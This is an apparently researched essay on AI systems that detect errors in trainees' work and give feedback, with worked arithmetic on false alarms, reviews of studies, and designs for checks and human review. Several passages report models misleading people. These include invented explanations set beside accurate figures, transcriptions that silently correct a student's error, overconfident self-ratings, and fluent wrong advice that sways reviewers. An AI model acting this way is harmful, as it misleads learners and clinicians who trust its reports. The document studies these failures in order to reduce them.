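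The prompt that produced these results is poorly suited to finding omissions. It described the steps as an "unbreakable" sequence and told the model to log the whole sequence twice, once for each round in the video, although it added that some of the last steps might be missing. This helped the model time the steps, and average accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.7%. But a model told to find every step may report a skipped one as done. The study does not report how many omissions the model noticed.

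Phan and colleagues based the advice on a separate anomaly detector, not on the list of steps. They trained it on the experienced nurses' body movements, cut into three-second segments. The detector repeatedly splits the movements into groups at random and flags a movement as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. A second program, SHAP, estimates how much each measurement, such as hand height, contributed to that result. Gemini received the SHAP chart and the video and wrote two or three sentences of advice for the student.

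Gemini's instructions show that the system was measuring whether students looked like nurses. The researchers told Gemini to report whether the detector had classified the performer as a student or a nurse, what the student had done well and what to improve. If the verdict was "nurse", Gemini was to cheer the student up. The advice therefore rests on the assumption that anything that makes a student look unlike a nurse needs to change. But a student may differ because she is shorter, left-handed or careful, and a bad habit that all the nurses share would pass as normal. Body position also shows little about how deep the catheter went. The dangers the researchers list, such as low oxygen and injury to the windpipe, probably depend more on the catheter than on posture.

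In the published example, a student moved from side to side and kept a hand low, which the researchers say could lead to arm fatigue. Nobody measured fatigue or tested whether raising the hand would reduce it. The detector showed only that this student's movements differed from the nurses'.

The researchers checked the feedback by hand against the video and the SHAP values, but they don't report how many messages they checked or how many failed. This kind of check can catch an invented movement, but it can't show that a real movement was a mistake. The system used no scored examples and gave no skill score, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test it with users. Their results are reasonable evidence that a general-purpose model can label the steps of a procedure, but they provide almost no evidence that its advice helps anyone.

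### How false alarms add up

Even with a correct standard to compare against, a fairly accurate recogniser can produce mostly wrong advice. Suppose a trainee performs 100 steps and gets 10 wrong. The recogniser catches 8 of the 10 errors but also flags 9 of the 90 correct steps. It has judged 89 of the 100 steps correctly, but 9 of the 17 pieces of advice the trainee receives are about steps she did right.

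In the table, the same recogniser checks the work of weaker and stronger trainees. Whatever the trainee's skill, it catches 80% of the wrong steps and flags 10% of the correct ones.

| Wrong steps in 100 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of advice that is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 86% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the steps are correct in every row, but the amount of useful advice decreases as the trainee improves. Better trainees therefore get a larger share of wrong advice, and any advice given to a trainee who made no mistakes would be wrong.

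Catching more errors would barely reduce the share of advice that is mistaken. If the recogniser caught all 10 errors in the original example, 9 of its 19 pieces of advice would still be mistaken. To reduce the share to 10%, it would have to flag only about 1 in 100 correct steps instead of 1 in 10, unless a check removed the false alarms before the trainee saw them.

The calculation assumes that the recogniser works equally well on everyone, which may be optimistic. In the toddler simulation, Wang and colleagues used an image model that compared each video frame with examples of 16 clinical actions. The model was less accurate for students whom the instructor had rated more competent (a correlation of −0.52 across 22 students). Weaker students spent more of their time at the monitor, which looks much the same in every video, while stronger students did more physical examination, which involves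 varied movements. The correlation persisted after the researchers controlled for video length and several other possible causes.

The study included only 22 students, and it measured how well the recogniser named actions, not how often it raised false alarms. If the pattern also holds for false alarms, more of the advice given to good trainees would be mistaken. With 5 wrong steps and a false-alarm rate of 15% instead of 10%, the share would be 78%. The suctioning results fit the same pattern, with the published figures averaging 76% accuracy on the nurses' videos and 82% on the students', but this is weak evidence because each group had only three people.

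Measured false-alarm shares are close to the one in the example. In *Automated Procedural Analysis via Video-Language Models for AI-assisted Nursing Skills Assessment*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open-weight model on nursing videos, then blanked out one action in a clip to test whether the model would detect a missing step. The best version caught 87% of the missing steps, but just over half of its alarms were false (48% precision). It placed the gap within one second of the right moment only 23% of the time.

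Training mostly made the model raise more alarms. Before training, it caught 33% of the missing steps with a precision of 50%, and no version's precision rose above 54%. The paper doesn't report what share of test clips had a missing step. If half did, flagging every clip would have given an F1 of 0.67, higher than the best model's 0.62. A blank screen is also a poor stand-in for an omission, because a real trainee who forgets a step carries on with the next one.

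Pronunciation training shows a similar pattern. *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 900 recordings of learners reading English sentences aloud. The audio version of GPT-4o caught 41% of the mispronounced words, and 47% of the words it flagged had been pronounced correctly. A smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task caught 88% of the mispronounced words, but 51% of the words it flagged had been pronounced correctly.

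Seven people nevertheless rated the fine-tuned model's advice higher overall, at 3.7 out of 5 against 3.1 for GPT-4o. They heard only 12 recordings, and the fine-tuned model may well deserve a better rating for catching more errors. But a system can get favourable ratings while being wrong about half the errors it reports, and learners who trust clear, friendly advice may act on it even when it is wrong. The models in these studies are well behind the best now available, so false alarms may be rarer today.

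### When the recogniser corrects the mistake

A recogniser can also make the opposite error and replace a student's mistake with the correct version. *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026) describes a student who writes 37 × 9 = 533 instead of 333. A model transcribing the page may write 333, even though it reads the first digit as a 5 when asked only about that digit. The student then gets the mark and no advice, and nobody working from the transcript can notice the mistake, because the equation in it is correct.

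To measure how often models correct a student's error when reading an equation, the researchers assembled false equations from real people's recorded pen strokes, so they knew which digits each image contained. They also estimated how often a model's ordinary confusions between digits would produce the right answer by accident. Each model read 300 false equations three times. GPT-6 Luna corrected the error in 3.4% of readings, or 31 times, compared with 4 expected from ordinary misreading. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.2% of readings, or 11 times, compared with an expected 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 1.1%, too few to rule out ordinary misreading. Ten open-weight models did so in 0.9% to 8.0% of readings.

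Those were clean images of single equations. In photographs of handwritten solutions with a planted error, the ten open-weight models replaced the wrong value with the correct one in 7% to 32% of readings. Telling the models to copy the page exactly, errors included, made these corrections rarer in all ten, but six still made them more often than their ordinary misreadings could explain.

Speech recognisers do the same to pronunciation. When Liu and colleagues had a recogniser transcribe the learners' speech and a language model look for errors in the transcript, no combination of the two caught more than 18% of the mispronounced words. Combinations with larger recognisers caught fewer than those with smaller ones of the same family. Developers build recognisers to understand people despite their accents, so a better one hides more of the errors the learner needs to hear about.

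In *Usefulness of Automatic Speech Recognition Assessment of Children With Speech Sound Disorders* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues tried to prevent this by fine-tuning a recogniser on 94 minutes of children's speech that included errors. Thirty Korean children aged 3 to 7 then named pictures in two standard tests, and speech therapists transcribed what they said. In each test, the recogniser disagreed with the therapists on nearly eight misarticulated sounds and about three correct ones per child.

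That is roughly three times as many, but the difference per sound is larger because the children got most sounds right. The published counts for consonants add up to disagreement between the recogniser and the therapists on 27% to 30% of the misarticulated ones and only 4% to 5% of the correct ones. The most common disagreements were errors that the recogniser transcribed as correct, such as a missing "l" in the Korean word for strawberry. Some of the mistakes may be the therapists', since people also find misarticulated sounds harder to transcribe.

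False alarms were a smaller problem here, as we would expect from the worked example, because the children made many errors. They misarticulated about 30% of the consonants. By a rough calculation, the therapists had accepted at most 13% of the consonants that the recogniser would have flagged. The greater risk is that a therapist who relies on the recogniser never treats a sound that needs work.

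This problem does not show in the overall score. For the percentage of consonants that each child pronounced correctly, the ICC between the recogniser and the therapists was 0.98. A clinic could reasonably use that percentage to judge how severe a child's difficulties are, but the recogniser could still produce a poor list of sounds to practise.

### Right verdict, wrong cause

The system may correctly mark an answer wrong but misidentify the cause. The answer to 52 − 38 is 14. A pupil who borrows a ten but forgets to take it off the 5 writes 24. A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column writes 26. If the recogniser reads the 24 as 26, the system still marks the answer wrong, but it then gives the pupil advice about a mistake he didn't make.

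*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of real pupils' handwritten and hand-drawn mathematics. Teachers had described each image and answered questions about it. Every model was 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate when describing work that contained an error than when describing correct work on the same problem. The gap remained after one of the researchers redrew a sample of the work neatly, so untidy handwriting was not the main reason.

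In some of their wrong descriptions, the models seem to have reported what a pupil should have done instead of what the pupil did. For four models that the researchers studied more closely, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of flawed work matched what most pupils with correct work had drawn or written. For example, one pupil drew 12 squares to stand for cups of red paint, and a model reported 9, the number in the correct solution. Advice based on that description would miss the mistake that the pupil needed help with.

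The models had the most trouble with questions about whether and where the pupil had gone wrong. Some reported errors in correct work, while others overlooked real ones, and the tendency changed between versions from the same company. On yes-or-no questions about whether part of the work was correct, some models did little better than chance. A teacher's description of the work helped, but the models still judged errors less accurately than they answered other kinds of question without a description, so misreading the work is only part of the problem.

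A builder can test the diagnosis separately in the same way, by giving the model a teacher's accurate description and checking the cause it names. Separate testing matters even when the system's scores are good. Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Towards explainable reference-free speech intelligibility evaluation of people with pathological speech*, had GPT models guess what patients with impaired speech had meant to say. The gap between the raw transcript and the guess closely followed experts' ratings of intelligibility, with absolute correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. But the guesses had word error rates of 20% to 55%. One guess turned a Dutch sentence about people each holding a small present into a sentence about a button. A therapist could use the score, but an explanation based on that guess would make no sense.

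### From a recognised action to a comment

*Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) examined the last step, writing the advice, using trainers' spoken comments to trainees in 33 robot-assisted operations. A recogniser predicted the instrument, action and tissue involved from a ten-second video clip, and GPT-4o then wrote a comment in the style of a trainer. A language model scored how well this comment matched the real trainer's, from 1 (opposite or unsafe) to 5 (a perfect match), with 3 counted as acceptable.

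| What GPT-4o worked from | Clips | Acceptable comments |
|---|---|---|
| Video and a description of the operation | 1,405 | 21% |
| The description and the predicted instrument, action and tissue | 1,405 | 33% |
| The same, only where the recogniser was confident | 307 | 42% |

The study's main result is that the share of acceptable comments rose from 21% to 42%, but only the rise to 33% was measured on the same clips. The rest came from leaving out more than three-quarters of the clips, and those that remained may have been easier. Withholding comments when the recogniser's confidence is low is sensible in practice, but trainees would then get far fewer comments, and more than half of those would still be unacceptable.

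GPT-4o needed the recogniser because it was only about as accurate as guessing when it had to identify the instrument, action and tissue itself. Its AUC, a measure of recognition on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.50 and 0.52. The specialised recogniser reached 0.74 for instruments and 0.79 for tissues but only 0.63 for actions, which are usually what the trainee is told to change.

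The test may be too strict, because a comment that differs from the trainer's could be equally good. It is also too easy in another way, because every clip came from a moment when a trainer had chosen to speak. The system never had to decide whether the trainee needed a comment, so the test couldn't show whether it would interrupt someone who was doing well. The automatic scores seem sound, since they agreed well with the average of two human raters (QWK 0.82), though on only 30 examples.

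Of 1,365 comments the researchers inspected, 37 received the lowest score. In 31 of those cases, the trainer had told the trainee to stop or not to do something, as in "don't buzz" (don't burn the tissue with an electrical instrument). GPT-4o receives a record of the instrument, action and tissue that cannot include the "don't", so its comment can recommend exactly what the trainer had forbidden. The researchers propose adding a tag that marks each action as something to do or something to avoid.

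## Checking advice before anyone sees it

A false alarm misleads a trainee only if she receives it as advice, so a builder can add automatic checks between the recogniser and the trainee. The table uses the example of the nursing student who used the child's weight in pounds and drew up 9.9 mL of fever medicine instead of 4.5 mL.

| Check, in order | What the system does | When the check stops the message |
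|---|---|---|
| Confirm the error | Reads the syringe again from another camera | The second reading is 4.5 mL, so the system drops the alarm |
| Attach the evidence | Saves the time stamp, the picture and the rubric item on dose calculation | It has no clear picture to save, so it drops the alarm |
| Find the remedy | Looks up the approved advice for mixing up pounds and kilograms | The list has no entry for this error, so an instructor writes the advice |
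| Judge the confidence | Compares the chance that the error is real with a threshold | The chance is too low, so the system withholds the advice |
| Judge the risk | Looks for the topic on a list of high-risk items | Drug doses are on the list, so an instructor sees the advice first |

### Confirming the suspected error

In the example with 100 steps, 10 of them wrong, the recogniser raised 8 true alarms and 9 false ones. The builder could set a stricter threshold, so that the recogniser raises an alarm only when the signs of an error are stronger, or keep the threshold and run a second check on the 17 alarms. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones.

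| Set-up | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of advice that is well founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 8 | 2 | 9 | 47% |
| Stricter threshold | 6 | 4 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Second check, independent | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 80% |
| Second check that repeats most of the recogniser's mistakes | 7.2 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 53% |

The figure of 80% holds only if the two checks fail independently. If a blurred frame hid the student's hand-washing from the recogniser, a second look at the same frame will probably miss it too. In the last row, the second check keeps 70% of the false alarms for reasons like this, and nearly half the advice is again mistaken. To find the real figure, the builder should run the second check on false alarms that the recogniser has raised. Randomly chosen correct steps are easier to judge, so testing on them would make the check look better than it is.

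Asking a model to review its own output is the easiest second check but probably the least independent. The model may repeat its misreading and then overrate the result, a tendency described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Another camera angle, the original audio or a different recogniser gives better confirmation.

A second model is not always a good reviewer of the first model's advice. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which one model writes feedback on computer science assignments and another either approves it or asks for a new version. Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback for comparison. The best prompted reviewer, OpenAI's o3-pro, matched 86% of their labels for invented or contradictory content. But most feedback contained none, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43, compared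 with about 0.70 among the human coders on a small practice set. Even 0.43 may overstate the agreement, because the coders could consult o3-pro's labels while they worked.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as a reviewer. It found invented content in 1% of the feedback written by ordinary GPT-4.1. But its kappa with the human labels on such content was only 0.36, and it may overlook the same errors as the model it reviewed, so the true rate could be much higher.

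### Verification before feedback

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), prompting a model to tutor a student often produces incorrect feedback or gives the solution away too early. Many researchers therefore have the system identify the student's error before it writes a reply. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) describes three ways to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. A classifier can label the step, a language model can describe the error, or a program can line up the student's steps with a reference solution. The reference solution offers the most independent evidence, but the student's steps won't match it if they follow a different valid method.

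Bhattacharyya, Riazi and Rooshenas (2025), in *Audited Reasoning Refinement*, applied verification earlier, while training the model that writes the feedback. They planted mistakes in 600 database diagrams. GPT-4o then audited a smaller model's reasoning about the training diagrams, removing errors it had wrongly reported and adding ones it had missed, and the smaller model learned from the corrected reasoning. On one difficult type of mistake, the smaller model's F1 rose from 68 to 89, compared with 82 for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o also judged the results, and all 150 test diagrams were variants of a single hospital database. The method looks promising for a course that sets the same kind of exercise every year, but the study doesn't show how well it would work on real students' mistakes.

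Retrieved examples can also reduce false alarms. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 925 clinical texts, about half of which contained one planted error. Without examples, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 27.7% of the correct texts. This fell to 24.4% with ten random examples and 21.1% with the ten most similar texts from a separate collection. The model caught about 67% of the errors with either kind of example, so using similar texts reduced false alarms with almost no loss in error detection. The researchers think that similar, error-free texts showed the model what normal documentation looks like.

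The choice of model mattered more than the examples. With retrieved examples, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 classified almost the same share of texts correctly, 73% and 74%. But the published figures imply that GPT-5 caught 95% of the errors and wrongly flagged 48% of the correct texts. A hospital comparing the two models on accuracy alone would miss how differently they behave.

Pronunciation feedback needs a different kind of check, because a sound can differ from the reference without being an error. A system that compares every learner with one accent will flag the same harmless difference each time, so running it again won't reveal the mistake. Older speech recognisers had roughly twice the error rate on non-native speech, as Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMersion*, so their feedback was least reliable for the people who needed it. A better check compares the flagged sound with a list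 of pronunciations that teachers accept and drops the flag if it finds a match. The builder should also count false alarms separately for each accent.

### Attaching the evidence

Every message should cite the rubric item at issue and the time stamp or quoted line that shows the error. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, calls such a link to the evidence a receipt and argues that each claim needs its own. He describes one case from real use in which Claude Fable 5 put accurate figures next to invented explanations. A single link for the whole message would have pointed to the figures and made the explanations look sound. His field is finance, but receipts would also help an instructor who signs off a trainee, because she can check them and cannot check a confidence score.

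Ordinary software can do part of this work by searching the transcript for the quoted words and rejecting the message if they aren't there. In *Be My Tutor* (2026), in which models tutor other models, the tutor must first name one technical concept from the question, and a program discards the feedback if that concept doesn't appear in the question's text. This catches comments on the wrong topic. A false statement about the right concept would still pass, as would a genuine quotation that doesn't support the criticism attached to it.

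Omissions are harder to check because there is no line to quote. The system can instead link to the part of the recording where the step should have happened. If the student's hands were out of view for some of that time, she may have done the step off camera, so the system should not report an omission.

### Using approved remedies

A model given the right answer can still explain it wrongly. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model had the instructors' correct answers in its prompt when it wrote feedback for 70 students on a mock statistics exam. Some of the feedback still gave misleading explanations of statistical concepts. The model also rejected 0.30 euros as an answer where the instructors had written 30 cents, a mistake a student could easily spot.

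It is safer to have the model select advice than write it. Clinicians or teachers prepare a short piece of advice for each common error, taken from a guideline or textbook, and record its source and date. The model picks an entry, and the program inserts the text unchanged. This prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the advice will be less personal, and an unusual error will have no entry.

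This design depends on picking the right entry. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted medical errors into ten types with clinicians' help, and a review found that 7.5% of the English test items were under the wrong type. About 60% of those mix-ups were between "management" and "treatment". A similar mistake here could give a trainee approved advice for a problem she doesn't have. Narrow entries such as "used pounds instead of kilograms" are harder to confuse than broad categories.

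### Deciding when to withhold advice

How sure the system should be before it gives advice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the chance that a suspected error is real, M the harm from missing a real error, and F the harm from a false correction. The average harm is (1 − p) × F if the system gives the advice and p × M if it withholds it. Advice is therefore worth giving when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M).

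Suppose the 100 steps are dose calculations by student nurses. A false alarm takes a minute to recheck, but a student may repeat a missed error with a patient. If the missed error is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Now suppose the steps are lines of algebra homework. The teacher will probably notice a missed error in the next lesson, but a false correction may persuade a pupil to abandon a method that works. If the false correction is three times as bad, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

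The same costs determine which set-up to choose. Each figure below is the number of missed errors times the cost of a missed error, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm.

| Set-up | Dose calculations | Algebra homework |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 49 | 29 |
| Stricter threshold | 82 | 9.4 |
| Second check, independent | 58 | 8.2 |

For the dose calculations, the recogniser alone is best, even though more than half of its alarms are false. Adding the second check removes 7.2 false alarms but misses 0.8 more real errors, so it is worth having only if a missed error is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Clinicians or teachers, not the programmer, should make the rough judgement of how bad each kind of mistake is. The wording of an alarm can also change how much harm it does. When the dose is right, "Please check this dose again" does less harm than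 "This dose is wrong". But students who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them all.

When a system withholds an uncertain correction, it should mark the step as unchecked rather than correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research in which telling students that a wrong answer was right did particular harm, because they rarely noticed the mistake.

### Whether stated confidence predicts errors

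The formula needs a realistic value for p, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), six models each answered 2,000 medical exam questions and rated their certainty from 0 to 100. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. The gap also varied by subject, from 4 points for skin conditions to 14 for social and preventive medicine, so a threshold that works for one kind of error may fail for another.

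Confidence helps in deciding which answers to withhold only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% sure has no average gap between confidence and accuracy, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of confidence in seven open-weight models that judged science answers against a rubric: stated confidence, the probability of the model's verdict, and agreement across five runs. Stated confidence came closest to actual accuracy, but it separated right verdicts from wrong ones only weakly, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing.

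Most of the models' confidence values were also above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have withheld little. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports the same pattern, with models usually giving figures between 80 and 100 in steps of five. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study, a school that required 90% accuracy could have kept about 31% of the larger models' verdicts on one set of short answers and only 4% on long chemistry answers.

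Newer models still differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. On Sánchez's quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the questions right and Gemini 84%. Changing the prompt can also change a model's confidence. In an epilepsy study, *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, worked examples raised confidence, as measured from the models' likelihood estimates, by about 14%, and high confidence still didn't guarantee a correct answer. A builder who changes the model or the examples should set the threshold again.

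A model's confidence is least trustworthy when the right answer is not among the choices. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose a wrong option 81% of the time, although its confidence had matched its accuracy well on the original questions. The test is somewhat unfair, since the questions still contained all the facts and lacked only the right answer. GPT-5 also became less sure, and a rule that withheld answers below 80% confidence would have stopped about three-quarters of the wrong ones. An advice system can create the same problem by asking which of five errors a student made when she made none of them, so the list should always include "no error" and "some other error".

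Combining several signals works better than using the model's stated confidence alone. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 4,600 science answers that a small open-weight model had marked right or wrong. Their measure combined the model's stated confidence, its probabilities, its consistency across runs, the answer's length, and how often human markers had given similarly worded answers different marks. Withholding the 40% of marks with the lowest combined confidence raised accuracy from 70% on all answers to about 90% on the rest. For every 100 answers, a person would have to mark 40, including about 16 that the model had got right, and about 6 wrong marks would still get through. Setting up the measure also required about 450 human-marked answers.

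### Sending high-risk items to a person

A person should review some advice however confident the system is, because a confident mistake about something like a drug dose is especially dangerous. The builder and the instructors can agree in advance on what needs review. The list might include doses, anything that could injure a patient's airway, signs of suicidal thoughts in an interview, and any advice that would change treatment. It should also include errors without an approved remedy and cases where the two checks disagree about something serious.

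The list of alarms has to be short enough for the staff to handle. If 30 students each perform 100 steps and 9 alarms per student remain after the second check, the system produces 270 messages. An instructor probably can't read all of them, but if a tenth are high-risk, she can read those 27. Each message should include its evidence so that she can look at the syringe, for example, before she reads the model's explanation.

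### Testing the advice itself

To test the advice separately from the scores, experts have to read it alongside the recording or text and answer three questions about each message. The examples below are invented.

| Advice to the student | Is the error real? | Is the remedy right? | Could following it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You used pounds. Convert the weight to kilograms first." | Yes | Yes | No |
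| "Your dose is too high. Halve your result." | Yes | No | Yes, to the next child |
| "Wash your hands before you touch the child." (She did.) | No | Yes, as a general rule | Little, but she may trust the system less |
| "You used the wrong syringe. Use the larger one." (Hers was right.) | No | No | Yes, small doses are harder to measure |

*GRADE* (2026) assesses separately whether a tutor's reply identifies the mistake, locates it, gives useful guidance and offers a concrete next step. A single overall rating would hide differences between these. The four criteria suit school mathematics, but a test of clinical advice also needs to cover possible harm.

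Rating how well a comment is expressed is no substitute for checking whether it is correct. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 4,210 comments by human surgical trainers on qualities such as clarity, urgency and actionability. Trainees more often changed what they were doing after comments that scored high on actionability and timeliness. The study did not examine whether the comments were correct. If trainees respond to a machine's advice in the same way, a wrong instruction will do more damage when it is specific and well timed.

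As with scores, at least two experts should judge each message separately, after looking at the student's work. They should also review a sample of work on which the system gave no advice, to count the errors it missed and the good advice it withheld. Harmful advice may be rare, so the sample of messages has to be large. If experts find no harmful message among 100, the true rate could still be about 3%. Finding none among 300 lowers that limit to about 1%, but a system that sends 270 messages per class could still send two or three harmful ones to each class.

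## Making human review catch wrong scores and advice

Having an instructor read the riskiest messages before they go out protects students only if she notices the wrong ones. Professional review is a common safeguard for automated scores and advice. Researchers have tested it by deliberately showing professionals wrong output, and the professionals failed to catch many of the errors. Researchers call this over-reliance or automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it.

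### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, but for half of the physicians the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. The group given the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free suggestions. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other group.

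These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the first group's suggestions were correct. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, the first-choice diagnosis was right about 29 percentage points less often in those cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course didn't fully protect physicians from wrong suggestions, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone took it. The trial also had no group that worked without the model.

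Clinical experience can greatly help reviewers catch a model's errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with a language model's estimate of the cancer risk. Each resident randomly received one of two versions of the survey, and every estimate that was right in one version was deliberately wrong in the other. Wrong estimates badly misled residents in their first three years but hardly affected those in their last two. When the patient had cancer, the junior residents chose the right management 48% of the time if the estimate was wrong, compared with 92% if it was right.

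*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which experience gave much less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The table shows how often the readers in both studies were right.

| Readers | With right advice | With wrong advice |
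|---|---|---|
| Residents, years 1 to 3 | 77% | 45% |
| Residents, years 4 and 5 | 91% | 89% |
| Mammogram readers, inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Mammogram readers, moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammogram readers, very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The first ten suggestions in the mammogram experiment were all right, which may have built trust that the residents never formed. A scoring system that works well for its first month could build the same trust in its reviewers. The residents' study was also small, with ten people at each level.

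Reviewers have to accept right advice as well as reject wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both abilities in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

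In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited passage supported the model's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The comparison was not randomised, and physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about attaching evidence to every message. A passage about the right disease can make a wrong claim look proven, so the reviewer has to check whether the passage establishes the claim or only concerns the same subject.

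Professionals sometimes resist bad advice well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an image-recognition model, not a language model, for reading lung samples. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its wrong prediction in only 12 of those 120. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in real consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a language model's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors copied little in ordinary use, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

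### Teachers who saw a wrong score

The main experiment on marking, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), involved 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an AI system, and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. The mark was either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

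| Version | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers were more willing to let a harsh mark stand when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 22% (the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%). The effect was clear among younger teachers, those with higher degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, but it is uncertain whether it differed between subgroups. The AI label had no detectable effect on how teachers treated lenient marks. Teachers generally rated the AI as less able and less fair than a colleague, but Megalokonomou told PsyPost that this distrust had not made them more vigilant (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still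 accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

The label may be a smaller part of the problem than the score itself. Even when the score was attributed to a colleague and the checklist made the right mark easy to work out, teachers ended up well over a point away from it. The experiment had no group that marked without seeing a score, so it can't show how much of this error came from seeing the 5. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a trial in the American Economic Association's registry, includes such a group. It compares teachers who see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with a one-sentence reason.

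The trials of wrong diagnostic advice involved only clinicians, and the experiment with a wrong mark involved only teachers. None of these studies tested teachers checking a model's written comments or clinical examiners checking a model's score for a student, so anyone who builds systems for those tasks has to extrapolate.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason is anchoring, in which seeing a number or answer first pulls a person's own judgement towards it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a dermatology experiment with nearly 800 people, in which even physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its diagnosis before forming their own.

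In the same experiment, a language model's fluent explanation raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the diagnosis was right and lowered it by about 21% when the diagnosis was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy stayed about the same, while medical students were swayed by wrong advice more than experienced doctors were. A trainee receiving corrective advice is closer to a layperson than to a physician, so she is poorly suited to be the final check on that advice.

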